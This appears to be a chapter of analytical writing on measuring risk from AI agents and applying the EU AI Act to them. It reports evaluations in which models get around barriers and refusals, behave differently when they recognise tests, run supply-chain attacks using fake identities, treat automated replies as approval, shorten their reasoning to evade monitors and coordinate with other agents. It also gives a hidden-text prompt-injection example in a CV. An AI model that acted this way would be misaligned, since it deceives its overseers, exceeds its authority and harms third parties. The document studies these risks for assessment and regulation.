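$$R(\pi, E) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \pi, E)\, S(\tau)$$

$\tau$ is a complete course of action, $S(\tau)$ is its severity, $\pi$ is the agent's way of behaving, and $E$ is its environment, including its instructions, tools and safeguards. The formula applies the AI Act's definition of risk to conduct. It doesn't require a stated purpose or a finite list of misuses, so the concept of risk still applies when the system chooses its own actions. The hard part is estimating the probability $P$.

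A safeguard on a pump has a simple effect on the sum. The dose limit catches some share of the double-struck keys and lets the rest through, without changing how often keys are double-struck. When the system is an agent, the safeguard is part of $E$, so adding one can change every probability in the sum, including those of actions it was not meant to affect.

Suppose the complaints agent tries to issue a refund above its limit in 100 of 1,000 cases. The manager installs a block that catches 90 of them and, using the same calculation as for the pump, expects ten improper refunds to remain. But in 30 of the blocked cases, the agent splits the refund into smaller payments that each fall within the limit, so 40 improper refunds get through. The block still prevents 60 improper refunds, but that is fewer than the expected 90, and 30 of the 40 that remain look proper in the accounts.

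These figures are invented, but developers can measure the effect. OpenAI gave its models office tasks that began just after the model had run into a barrier, such as being denied access. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 per cent. In a different test, a second AI model reviewed a command and refused it. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by sending much the same command again, while Astra never tried. Most of the office tasks had low stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its other safeguards. Even so, how often the models tried to get past a barrier depended heavily on both the model and the barrier.

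Security engineers ask who might attack, how skilled they are and how long they have, because an intruder, unlike a worn part, reacts to a lock. Their estimates can go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

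AISI had told these models to break in, so the result shows what they can do rather than what they tend to do. The conditions also favoured the attacker. The network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, Engadget reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

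### Twenty attempts at one barrier

An agent that fails to get past a barrier can try again. If the barrier stops 90 per cent of attempts and the agent makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that the barrier stops them all is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, so the agent has about an 88 per cent chance of getting through. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the barrier would have to stop about 99.95 per cent of attempts.

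Real attempts are rarely independent, so the calculation can overstate or understate the agent's chance of getting past a barrier. Repeating a command that the barrier always blocks is no more likely to succeed in 20 attempts than in one, but an agent that learns from each failure has a better chance than the calculation suggests. The models that broke into Zero Energy are an example of this second, more worrying case. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

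By the same arithmetic, limiting the number of attempts would reduce the risk. Suppose each blocked attempt has an even chance of alerting someone who stops the agent. The probability of getting through falls from 88 per cent to about 18 per cent, even though the barrier is no better. If someone stops the agent after the first blocked attempt, the probability falls to 10 per cent. An assessor therefore needs to know what happens after an attempt is blocked, as well as how often the barrier blocks attempts.

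### What clean tests can show

Suppose a developer runs an agent 3,000 times and sees no harm. The true rate of harm may be zero, or it may just be too low to have shown up. If each run causes harm with probability $p$, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This drops to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.1 per cent, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. (As a shortcut, statisticians divide three by the number of clean runs.)

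If customers then run the agent 100,000 times a day, the test results are compatible with up to about 100 harmful runs a day, though the actual number may be lower. To lower that bound to one a day, the developer would need about 300,000 clean test runs. This is feasible when tests are short, but at $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the runs would cost about $50 million.

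In one large-scale test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final step of each, while another language model simulated the tools. An AI monitor graded Astra's actions from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 tasks, or 0.063 per cent, at grade 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. At 100,000 tasks a day, Astra's rate would mean about 63 flags.

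Neither model received a grade of 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, such an action could still occur in up to about one task in 18,000. These results suggest that an agent's behaviour can be quantified, and they are useful for comparing the two models on the same work and for giving an idea of scale. But they count flags rather than harms, and they leave out anything the monitor missed.

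### When a model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a system behaves in testing as it does in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to detect the tests and behave differently. A language model may also detect a test and behave differently, even if nobody planned it. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real.

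Newer models seem to often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples. At the setting comparable to GPT-5.5's, the figures were 41.1 per cent for Astra and 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

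Making tests more realistic helps to some extent. In the simulation based on staff coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with only 0.76 per cent in the original work. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. The comparison between the models may well hold up, although the check covers only awareness that a model puts into words. Concealing the test is also hard. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

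Clean test runs are weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them. Only 1,500 of the developer's 3,000 clean runs are then evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound doubles to 0.2 per cent, or 200 harmful runs a day. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and running more tests would not help. This comes close to the failure of principle that Faroldi describes, at least for anyone who relies on this sort of test alone.

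Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that nobody can get hurt. This makes a result that AISI published in September 2026 harder to interpret. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI put it into simulations of difficult hacking exercises. In the simulations, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the agent touched, so it could not reach a real system. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

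A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The targets were outside the exercise. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

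The rate depended heavily on the instructions. In what appears to be the same evaluation, OpenAI reports that Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly, roughly a thirtyfold reduction. It isn't clear why 12 per cent is so much lower than 29.2 per cent.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring approval before risky actions would give little protection if the system accepted a reply like that.

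Astra's reasoning often mentioned that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were, the result is much weaker evidence about real systems. AISI treats this as the main limitation but thinks the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The incidents at Anthropic give some reason to agree, since models there mistook real companies for simulated ones and attacked them.

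The same two models ranked the other way round in another test. OpenAI gave them especially hard hacking tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a neighbouring system that was not a legitimate target. GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked it. Both tests set a difficult exercise in which a model could leave its permitted scope, yet a different model looked more dangerous in each. A regulator could not use these results to give each model a single risk figure, because the rate depends on both the model and the setting.

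OpenAI built its decoy test after the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI based its simulations on earlier attacks. Past incidents are a good source of tests, but AISI also wants to find failures that no earlier model has shown. It calls this an "urgent and open technical question", according to Help Net Security.

### Many copies of one model

An average of 100 harmful runs a day can arise in very different ways. If 100,000 runs are independent and each goes wrong with probability 0.1 per cent, nearly every day will have between 70 and 130 harmful runs. But copies of one model share the same training, so they can fail together. Suppose they all behave well unless a popular payment service sends them a certain error message, which happens on one day in a thousand. All 100,000 runs go wrong on that day and none do on the other 999, which also averages 100 a day.

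The average is still 100 bad payments a day. A bank can probably cope with 100 a day more easily than with 100,000 in an afternoon, so severity here is more than the sum of the separate harms. Testing is also much less informative, because a developer could run the agent 3,000 or 300,000 times on any of the other 999 days and see nothing wrong.

Pumps that run the same software can share weaknesses too, but shared weaknesses matter especially when developers use one AI model to check another. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of harmful actions will get past both. If 30 per cent of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, about 3.5 per cent will. The share of common errors is hard to estimate before something has gone wrong.

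Agents can also influence one another. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on OpenAI's decoy test, 43 per cent contained speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also placed a simulated message board full of improper instructions where agents would find it during a browsing task. Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent of runs and followed none of the instructions.

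This improvement suggests that developers can reduce the danger. However, OpenAI says that these measurements do not cover agents working for the same user in its Codex coding software, though it noticed such agents communicating in internal tests. When agents pool their work, as they did in the July attack, an assessor also cannot estimate their combined risk by multiplying the risk of one agent by the number of agents.

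### Four ways to assess the risk anyway

For agents in closed settings, Faroldi himself proposes two measures, both applied to an agent and its environment as a pair. One is the expected gap between the agent's performance and that of an ideal agent in the same setting, given some ranking of courses of action. If ideal handling of complaints scores 100 on the manager's scale and the agent averages 97, the risk is 3. To use this measure, the assessor has to know what ideal handling would be.

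His other measure is the expected number of rule violations. The assessor lists constraints, such as using only permitted actions or not deceiving anyone, estimates how likely the agent is to break each one, and adds up the probabilities. An agent that leaks data in one run out of 1,000 and gives a false report in one out of 100 has an expected 0.011 violations per run. The assessor would presumably want to weight violations by severity, since leaking medical records is worse than falsely claiming to have finished a spreadsheet.

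OpenAI already publishes something similar. In simulated office work, GPT-6 Astra caused a bad outcome in 3.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models were also told when to ask for the user's approval, the rates were 3.0 per cent for Astra and 8.0 per cent for Sol. Those instructions cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent but made no real difference to Astra's data leaks. OpenAI designed the tasks to invite mistakes, so the rates are not forecasts of everyday use.

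Constraints are easier to write than a description of ideal conduct, and an assessor can write many of them before knowing where the agent will work. But the probabilities hold only for the setting in which someone measured them, so the method must assume that the setting stays closed and that violations are visible. Faroldi thinks nobody can estimate these probabilities for truly general agents, and he would have the law address its norms directly to such agents.

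Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to study accidents that are too rare to count. They trace the chain of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each event given the ones before it, and multiply these probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a three-part version of the method for AI. Assessors sample the space of possible hazards, aspect by aspect. They model the pathways from each hazard to harm by tracing causes forwards and backwards. They also record their uncertainty and the reasoning behind their judgements, with a workbook to guide them.

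Sampling partly answers Faroldi's point about open-ended behaviour, because it does not depend on a complete list. But a rough calculation for the July hacking exercise shows what the method needs. OpenAI's models had never solved about 22 per cent of the tasks. In the later decoy test, Sol went out of bounds in about 55 per cent of the hardest cases. If we invent the remaining figures and assume that isolation fails against 1 per cent of such agents and that monitors miss 10 per cent of those that escape, multiplying all four rates gives about one undetected escape per 8,000 agents. For 1,200 independent agents, about the number in July, the chance of at least one undetected escape would be roughly 14 per cent.

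The actual outcome was far worse than that. The reasoning monitors were not in use, and the agents shared what they learned, so hundreds could use a way out that one had found. A good assessor would have included both possibilities, but would have had to think of them beforehand. The method has to assume that the sampled pathways include the important ones and that each estimate accounts for how the agent will respond to earlier safeguards.

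System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, does not use probabilities. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for complex systems in which accidents can happen even when no component has failed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. Then they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what feedback returns. They ask whether each command could be dangerous if it is omitted, given when it should not be, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous case. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to a published safety case for an AI agent working inside an AI company.

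In OpenAI's own safeguards, for example, an AI monitor reads Astra's actions and written reasoning, and alerts a person who can stop the run. That person might never stop it, because the monitor missed something, or might stop it only after the data had leaked. The monitor also relies partly on reasoning that Astra itself writes. OpenAI found that merely telling Astra its reasoning was monitored could lead it to write much less, which occasionally let it evade monitors that saw only the reasoning.

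An analyst can find that weakness without estimating how often it matters, which is an advantage when the kind of system is new. But STPA assumes that the analyst can draw the control structure and that it will stay mostly the same. Agents that recruit other agents add connections to it while they work. Without probabilities, a regulator also cannot use the analysis to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

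Some researchers want software to assess agents while they are in use. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) has a language model score each proposed action on dimensions such as privacy and fairness, then combines the scores into a number from 0 to 100. In its sample scale, an action below 30 goes ahead automatically and one above 60 goes to a human. This may be a sensible way to decide which actions people should review, but the score is not a probability, so an action that scores 60 does not necessarily cause harm twice as often as one that scores 30.

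In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a continual estimate that does use probabilities. They define risk as expected harm over a period, much like the sum above, and divide it among three sources: the agent's data, its hardware and its model. Each source has a budget, which is the most risk the operator will accept from it. A monitoring program predicts how the agent and its environment will interact and measures how far events depart from the prediction. It then infers which source might explain the difference and updates its estimates. If the risk gets too high, the program imposes a restriction, such as changing the model's configuration or reducing its computing power.

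The aim is to keep all three risks within budget over a set period with high probability, say 95 per cent. If the program estimates an 8 per cent chance of exceeding a budget in the next week, it must act now, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. This approach suits a system whose behaviour changes after release much better than a single assessment would.

Banerjee and Raju explicitly assume that the monitor can see everything the agent receives and does, though not its internal workings; that the underlying risks change more slowly than the agent's moment-to-moment behaviour; and that someone has given the monitor a way to intervene. The guarantees about true risk also require the monitor's estimates of the probability of a breach to be well calibrated, so that breaches it puts at 8 per cent happen about 8 per cent of the time. Checking this requires a record of breaches, and nobody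 wants to collect one for the worst harms. The three-way division leaves out human oversight, outside tools and other agents unless the operator adds them.

If an agent has behaved well for months, perhaps because it recognised that someone was watching, the monitor has nothing unusual to detect. When the monitor does restrict the agent, the restriction becomes part of the agent's environment, and the agent may look for a way round it.

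## Does the EU AI Act's test of intended purpose work for agents?

The EU AI Act mostly classifies AI systems by the purpose their providers state, before anyone has used them. High-risk systems must meet detailed safety requirements, while most others are subject to few rules or none. An agent that takes on work nobody gave it could therefore do a high-risk job without being classified as high-risk or having to meet those requirements.

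Suppose a company buys a general office assistant, an agent that can read files, send email and book meetings. The hiring manager has 300 job applications waiting and tells the assistant to clear the hiring backlog by Friday. She wants it to acknowledge each application, file it and ask for missing documents. The assistant does all that, but to clear the backlog it also chooses to rank the applicants, though nobody asked for a ranking, and then invites the top 20 to interviews and rejects the other 280.

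The best guide to how regulators would handle this case is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version yet. In September, the page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on its help site for the Act still described them as a draft, with a consultation that had closed on 23 July. The Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

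### Is the assistant high-risk?

The assistant is an AI system, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's existing definitions cover agents. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people therefore apply whatever the assistant's risk class, as do the transparency rules if the assistant interacts with people.

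A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers regulated products and their safety components, such as the software in a medical device, and does not apply to this case. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, particularly analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. If the developer had sold the assistant as a tool for ranking applicants, it would clearly be high-risk.

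However, Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" in these ways. In its draft, the European Commission equates this phrase with the intended purpose "as defined by the provider", and concludes that a system whose purpose includes none of the listed uses cannot be high-risk under Annex III. The provider has to make the assessment before the system goes on sale, and the test does not cover what the assistant later does with 300 applications.

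The result therefore depends on how the developer described the assistant. For example, three developers might sell the same software. The first advertises it for any office work and excludes no uses. The second rules out recruitment in its terms of service, but its website shows the assistant sorting CVs. The third clearly rules out recruitment in its terms, instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

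The Commission would treat the first two assistants as high-risk. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not count if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The third developer meets the draft's conditions, so its assistant is not classed as high-risk.

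A provider could challenge the first of these results in court, because Article 3 separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, while the Commission uses foreseeability to help decide the intended purpose. Still, the Commission's reading seems sound, because a developer that advertises an assistant for any office work has stated a purpose that includes hiring.

It would also make an assistant with no exclusions high-risk for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and everything else in Annex III that people could foreseeably use it for. Nannini and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for sellers of general agent platforms, who can either restrict the purpose, both by contract and by technical means, or design for the most demanding class of use they can foresee. Most sellers will presumably restrict the purpose, since writing an exclusion takes little effort. The draft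 requires them to describe limitations clearly and coherently, but that requirement doesn't cover building the limitations into the software. The third developer could exclude recruitment in every document and still sell an assistant that ranks applicants whenever it encounters CVs.

Even within recruitment, some tasks are exempt. Under Article 6(3), a system for an Annex III use is not high-risk if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Converting the format of CVs or sorting degrees into standard categories could qualify, but scoring, ranking or profiling applicants could not. A system that ranks applicants is not exempt even if a manager reviews the ranking, because the European Commission's reading of high-risk use covers any evaluation that appreciably influences the decision.

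The manager in the example wanted only exempt tasks. The assistant went from filing applications to ranking them during one job, and no person decided that it should.

### Who sets the purpose of a general assistant?

Lawyers have read the draft guidelines differently. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose tool defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* treats the provider's stated purpose as the main test for Annex III.

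The Act's wording supports the reading that a system has an intended purpose before a customer uses it. Article 3 defines that purpose by what the provider intends, not what the user intends. Under Article 25, a customer becomes a provider if they modify a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This rule only makes sense if the system already had a purpose for the customer to modify.

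DLA Piper is still right to warn that a customer that puts an assistant to a high-risk use may take on a provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the same warning to organisations that use a general tool for a high-risk purpose or build an agent to sift CVs. But the rule about changing the purpose applies only to systems that are not already high-risk. A company that ranks applicants with the first developer's assistant has not changed its purpose, because the advertised purpose already included hiring. The company therefore remains a deployer, and the developer remains the provider.

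Mondaq's *EU AI Act* goes too far in warning that disclaimers cannot keep a system out of the high-risk class if people will realistically use it for a high-risk purpose. In its draft, the Commission rejects only a bare disclaimer that the rest of the provider's material contradicts. A consistent exclusion would still keep the system out of that class, even if some customers were likely to ignore it.

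### Agents made of several systems

Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, a second compares them with the job advertisement, and a third books interviews. Each might look procedural, but together they choose the candidates. The European Commission would treat the combination as a single high-risk system and deny the exemption to its parts. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of agents that supply data to a decision-making system. This rule prevents a developer from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a product into parts that look harmless separately.

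The draft is less clear about cases where an agent creates the combination itself, perhaps by sending the CVs to a scoring tool it found on the company's network. One passage refers to systems whose "joint outputs" influence a decision, which would cover this. But the sentence about agents applies only if their linked actions serve "an intended high-risk purpose", and here nobody intended one. The Commission could remove this doubt in the final version by adding a few words about combinations that an agent assembles while it works.

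### Who is the provider if nobody changed the purpose?

If the company bought its assistant from either of the first two developers, the developer is the provider of a high-risk system and the company is its deployer. The unrequested ranking does not change either role. The third developer's assistant is a harder case because it was not high-risk when the company bought it.

Article 25 makes someone other than the original provider responsible if they put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. All three require a person or organisation to act. The company had no high-risk system to rebrand or modify, so it could be responsible under Article 25 only if it changed the system's intended purpose.

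A regulator could argue that it did, because the manager used the assistant for hiring, which the documents ruled out. This argument has some merit if the documents exclude all recruitment work. But she meant the assistant to file and acknowledge applications. Article 6(3) would probably exempt those tasks, so her intended use would not have made the system high-risk. If she discovered the ranking on Friday and gave the assistant the next backlog anyway, though, the company would be knowingly using it to rank applicants.

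For the first backlog, nobody seems to have been the provider of a high-risk system, even though an AI system decided the outcome of 300 applications. The applicants still have some protection. Nannini and colleagues point out that recruitment agents also come under the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions, and those rules don't depend on what the developer wrote. But nobody had a duty under the AI Act to test the ranking for bias beforehand.

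Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 kept the three situations in which a customer becomes the provider, but rewrote the consequences. The original provider must cooperate with the new one, which includes handing over technical documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and how it fails, and giving access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

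The third developer's exclusion therefore keeps the assistant out of the high-risk class and also frees the developer from having to help the company comply if the company later uses the assistant to rank applicants. The company would then be responsible for the safety of a system it may be unable to examine. Another part of Article 25 requires suppliers of AI models, tools and services used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on information and technical access. That requirement may give the company the access it needs, but it is unclear how the two rules fit together. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

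### Is the ranking foreseeable misuse?

The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers human behaviour and interaction with other systems, but does not mention unexpected conduct by the system itself. The ranking still fits the definition fairly well, because it results from foreseeable human behaviour, in this case a vague instruction. Managers often give such instructions, and a developer should expect that an agent with 300 CVs and a deadline might start sorting them. If the company's recruitment software has an empty score field and the assistant fills it in, the part about other systems may apply too.

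Some conduct fits the test of intended purpose much less well. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes an agent that wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its software contribution in February 2026. If no instruction led to the attack, it is hard to call it a "use" of the agent. Developers who have read about the incident can foresee that an agent might do something similar, but they would be predicting the agent's behaviour, not a human's.

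For a high-risk system, this may not matter much. Article 9 also requires the provider to deal with foreseeable risks that arise when people use the system as intended, and an agent that misbehaves during ordinary work creates such a risk. But Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and misuse cannot make a system high-risk because misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. The third developer therefore has no duty under Article 9 to consider the ranking, even if it was foreseeable.

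Nannini and colleagues suggest a broader approach to classification, in which the provider asks what deployers will use the agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. This is sensible and resembles how the Commission treats an assistant with no exclusions. But the draft does not support this approach for an assistant whose exclusions are clear and consistent.

Lawmakers could have written a test based on what a system does, as they did for a different problem in the 2026 regulation. That regulation bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems without adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works. A provider of the second kind of system could not avoid the ban by putting a narrow exclusion in its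 documents.

Similarly, under the rules on products, an AI component is a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its provider describes it differently. Mondaq gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient but whose failure could produce carbon monoxide.

Under a test like this for Annex III, classification would depend on whether ranking applicants is a foreseeable result of giving the assistant office work, and whether the developer took reasonable steps to prevent it. The third developer would then have a reason to build its exclusion into the software. The objection is that almost any general agent can foreseeably do almost anything on the list, so the high-risk class could grow very large. Its size would depend heavily on how demanding the safeguards had to be.

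### Managing the risk of a high-risk assistant

If the assistant is high-risk, as the first developer's would be, its provider must meet requirements including those in Articles 9, 14 and 15, which the 2026 regulation did not amend.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and evaluate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them and update the analysis with data from actual use. This suits agents better than a single approval before sale would. For example, the provider could give the assistant 1,000 simulated backlogs without asking for a ranking and count how often it produces one. The provider could then remove the ranking feature and check whether the assistant gets much the same result by sorting applicants by years of experience.

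Tests like these work only for behaviour that somebody thought to look for. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the office assistant, the inventory would show that it can read applications and send email to applicants. A provider could work out from those two facts that the assistant might reject an applicant, even if the documents never mention hiring. Because the inventory is based on what the agent can do, it is useful where the stated purpose is uninformative.

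As a remedy, Nannini and colleagues recommend keeping an agent's permissions to a minimum and enforcing them outside the language model. In their example, an email agent needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The office assistant might be allowed to send applicants only acknowledgements from a fixed template. It could still rank them, but it couldn't tell 280 people that they had been rejected.

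### Can anyone oversee it?

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Gardhouse and Oueslati think this underestimates how hard it is to stop an agent. An agent acts quickly, some of its actions can't be undone, and there may be no safe state to return to. They report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud business. If the office assistant sends one email a second, it can reject 280 applicants in less than five minutes, and it will have finished by the time the manager presses the stop button.

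This is a good criticism of stop buttons, but Article 14 also covers other kinds of oversight. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. For an agent that can reject applicants, that could well mean a person must approve every rejection before it goes out. Nannini and colleagues develop a similar idea, in which software classifies each action as the agent proposes it, then sets the level of human involvement based on factors such as the model's confidence and who the action affects.

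A manager who has to approve 280 rejection emails one at a time may soon stop reading them, and nurses have already had a similar problem with infusion pumps. She might do better if the assistant held all the emails for a day and showed her the ranking, the reasons for it and a sample of the applications near the bottom. Gardhouse and Oueslati would add automatic logs and software that detects unusual behaviour, and they criticise the Act for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention. A standard could require all of these measures without any change to Article 14, but until somebody writes one, each provider has to guess how much oversight is enough.

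### Is the ranking accurate?

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that accuracy is a poor measure for many agents because their tasks have no single correct answer. Their example is an agent that allocates housing assistance and has to balance speed, equity and fraud prevention.

Hiring has the same problem. Two competent managers could put the 300 applicants in different orders, and nobody could prove either of them wrong. A provider can still check whether the assistant read each applicant's qualifications correctly, and whether changing only the name on a CV changes the ranking. These checks would catch many bad rankings but would not establish that a ranking was right.

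Gardhouse and Oueslati find robustness more promising, although they say the Act's approach to it is narrow and focuses on technical backups. They are more concerned about objectives that gradually shift and failures that appear only after long use. The Act's text seems broader than they suggest. It requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to withstand errors that arise from interaction with people and other systems, and it lists technical backups as one way to achieve this. An assistant whose standards for applicants changed from month to month would not be performing consistently.

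Gardhouse and Oueslati make a similar complaint about security. They think the attacks listed in the Act, such as poisoned training data, reflect older threats. In a newer attack, prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a job applicant could add white text to the white background of her CV, telling the assistant to rank her first. But the Act's list also includes inputs designed to make a model err, and the doctored CV seems to be one of those. The provider's duty is therefore reasonably clear, though it may be unclear how to fulfil it.

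The Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights has a gap that is harder to close through interpretation. The duty applies only to some deployers of high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and Oueslati note that it excludes many private uses, including employment. A private company that ranks job applicants with AI therefore doesn't have to make this assessment, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list largely because it affects people's rights and careers.

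### When does drift become a substantial modification?

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This rule is fairly easy to apply when the developer replaces the underlying model, but much harder when the system's behaviour changes during use.

Suppose the first developer's assistant passes its assessment and keeps notes on what each customer likes. The hiring manager happens to choose several applicants from two universities. The assistant records this, and after three months it ranks graduates of those universities near the top of every list. Neither the developer nor the manager has changed anything on purpose.

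The new preference could disadvantage some groups of applicants, so it may well affect the system's compliance with the Act. If it does, and it counts as a change to the system that the provider had not planned for, it would be a substantial modification.

A stored note that alters later rankings looks like a change to the system, because the notes are part of what produces its output. But an agent can also behave differently because its surroundings have changed, for example when the company installs new recruitment software. The assistant itself is then the same as before, and it would be odd to say that the new software had modified it. An agent falls between these cases if it drifts during one long task, as some did in the stock-trading experiments, and returns to normal when the next task begins.

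The Act allows a system to keep learning after it is sold. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A statement that an assistant may adapt to its users would hardly be enough, since it would cover any change. The provider needs to state limits and check that the system stays within them.

For example, the provider could run the same 500 anonymised applications through the assistant each month and require that at least 45 of the original top 50 stay in the top 50. If only 31 remain in the third month, the assistant has moved outside the planned range, and the provider should reset the assistant's notes or reassess it. These numbers are invented, and a stable ranking can still be unfair, but the test would give the provider a definite threshold for acting.

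Without a way to trace changes in the system's behaviour, the provider cannot tell whether the system in use is still the one it assessed. If 5,000 companies use an assistant that keeps separate notes for each, there may soon be 5,000 slightly different systems. This helps explain why Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Their conclusion does not cover agents whose drift the provider can trace, or agents that are not high-risk.

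If the assistant drifts without anyone modifying it, the original developer remains the provider and is still responsible. A change can be a substantial modification even if no person made it, but Article 25 transfers the provider's duties only to someone who makes such a modification.

The rule does nothing about the third developer's assistant. If that assistant drifts from filing applications to ranking them, its intended purpose has not changed, because its documents still exclude recruitment. The provision on substantial modifications applies only to systems that were already high-risk.

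### Dates and standards

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also exempts many systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, until someone significantly changes their design. An agent whose behaviour drifts without a change to its design would probably keep this exemption.

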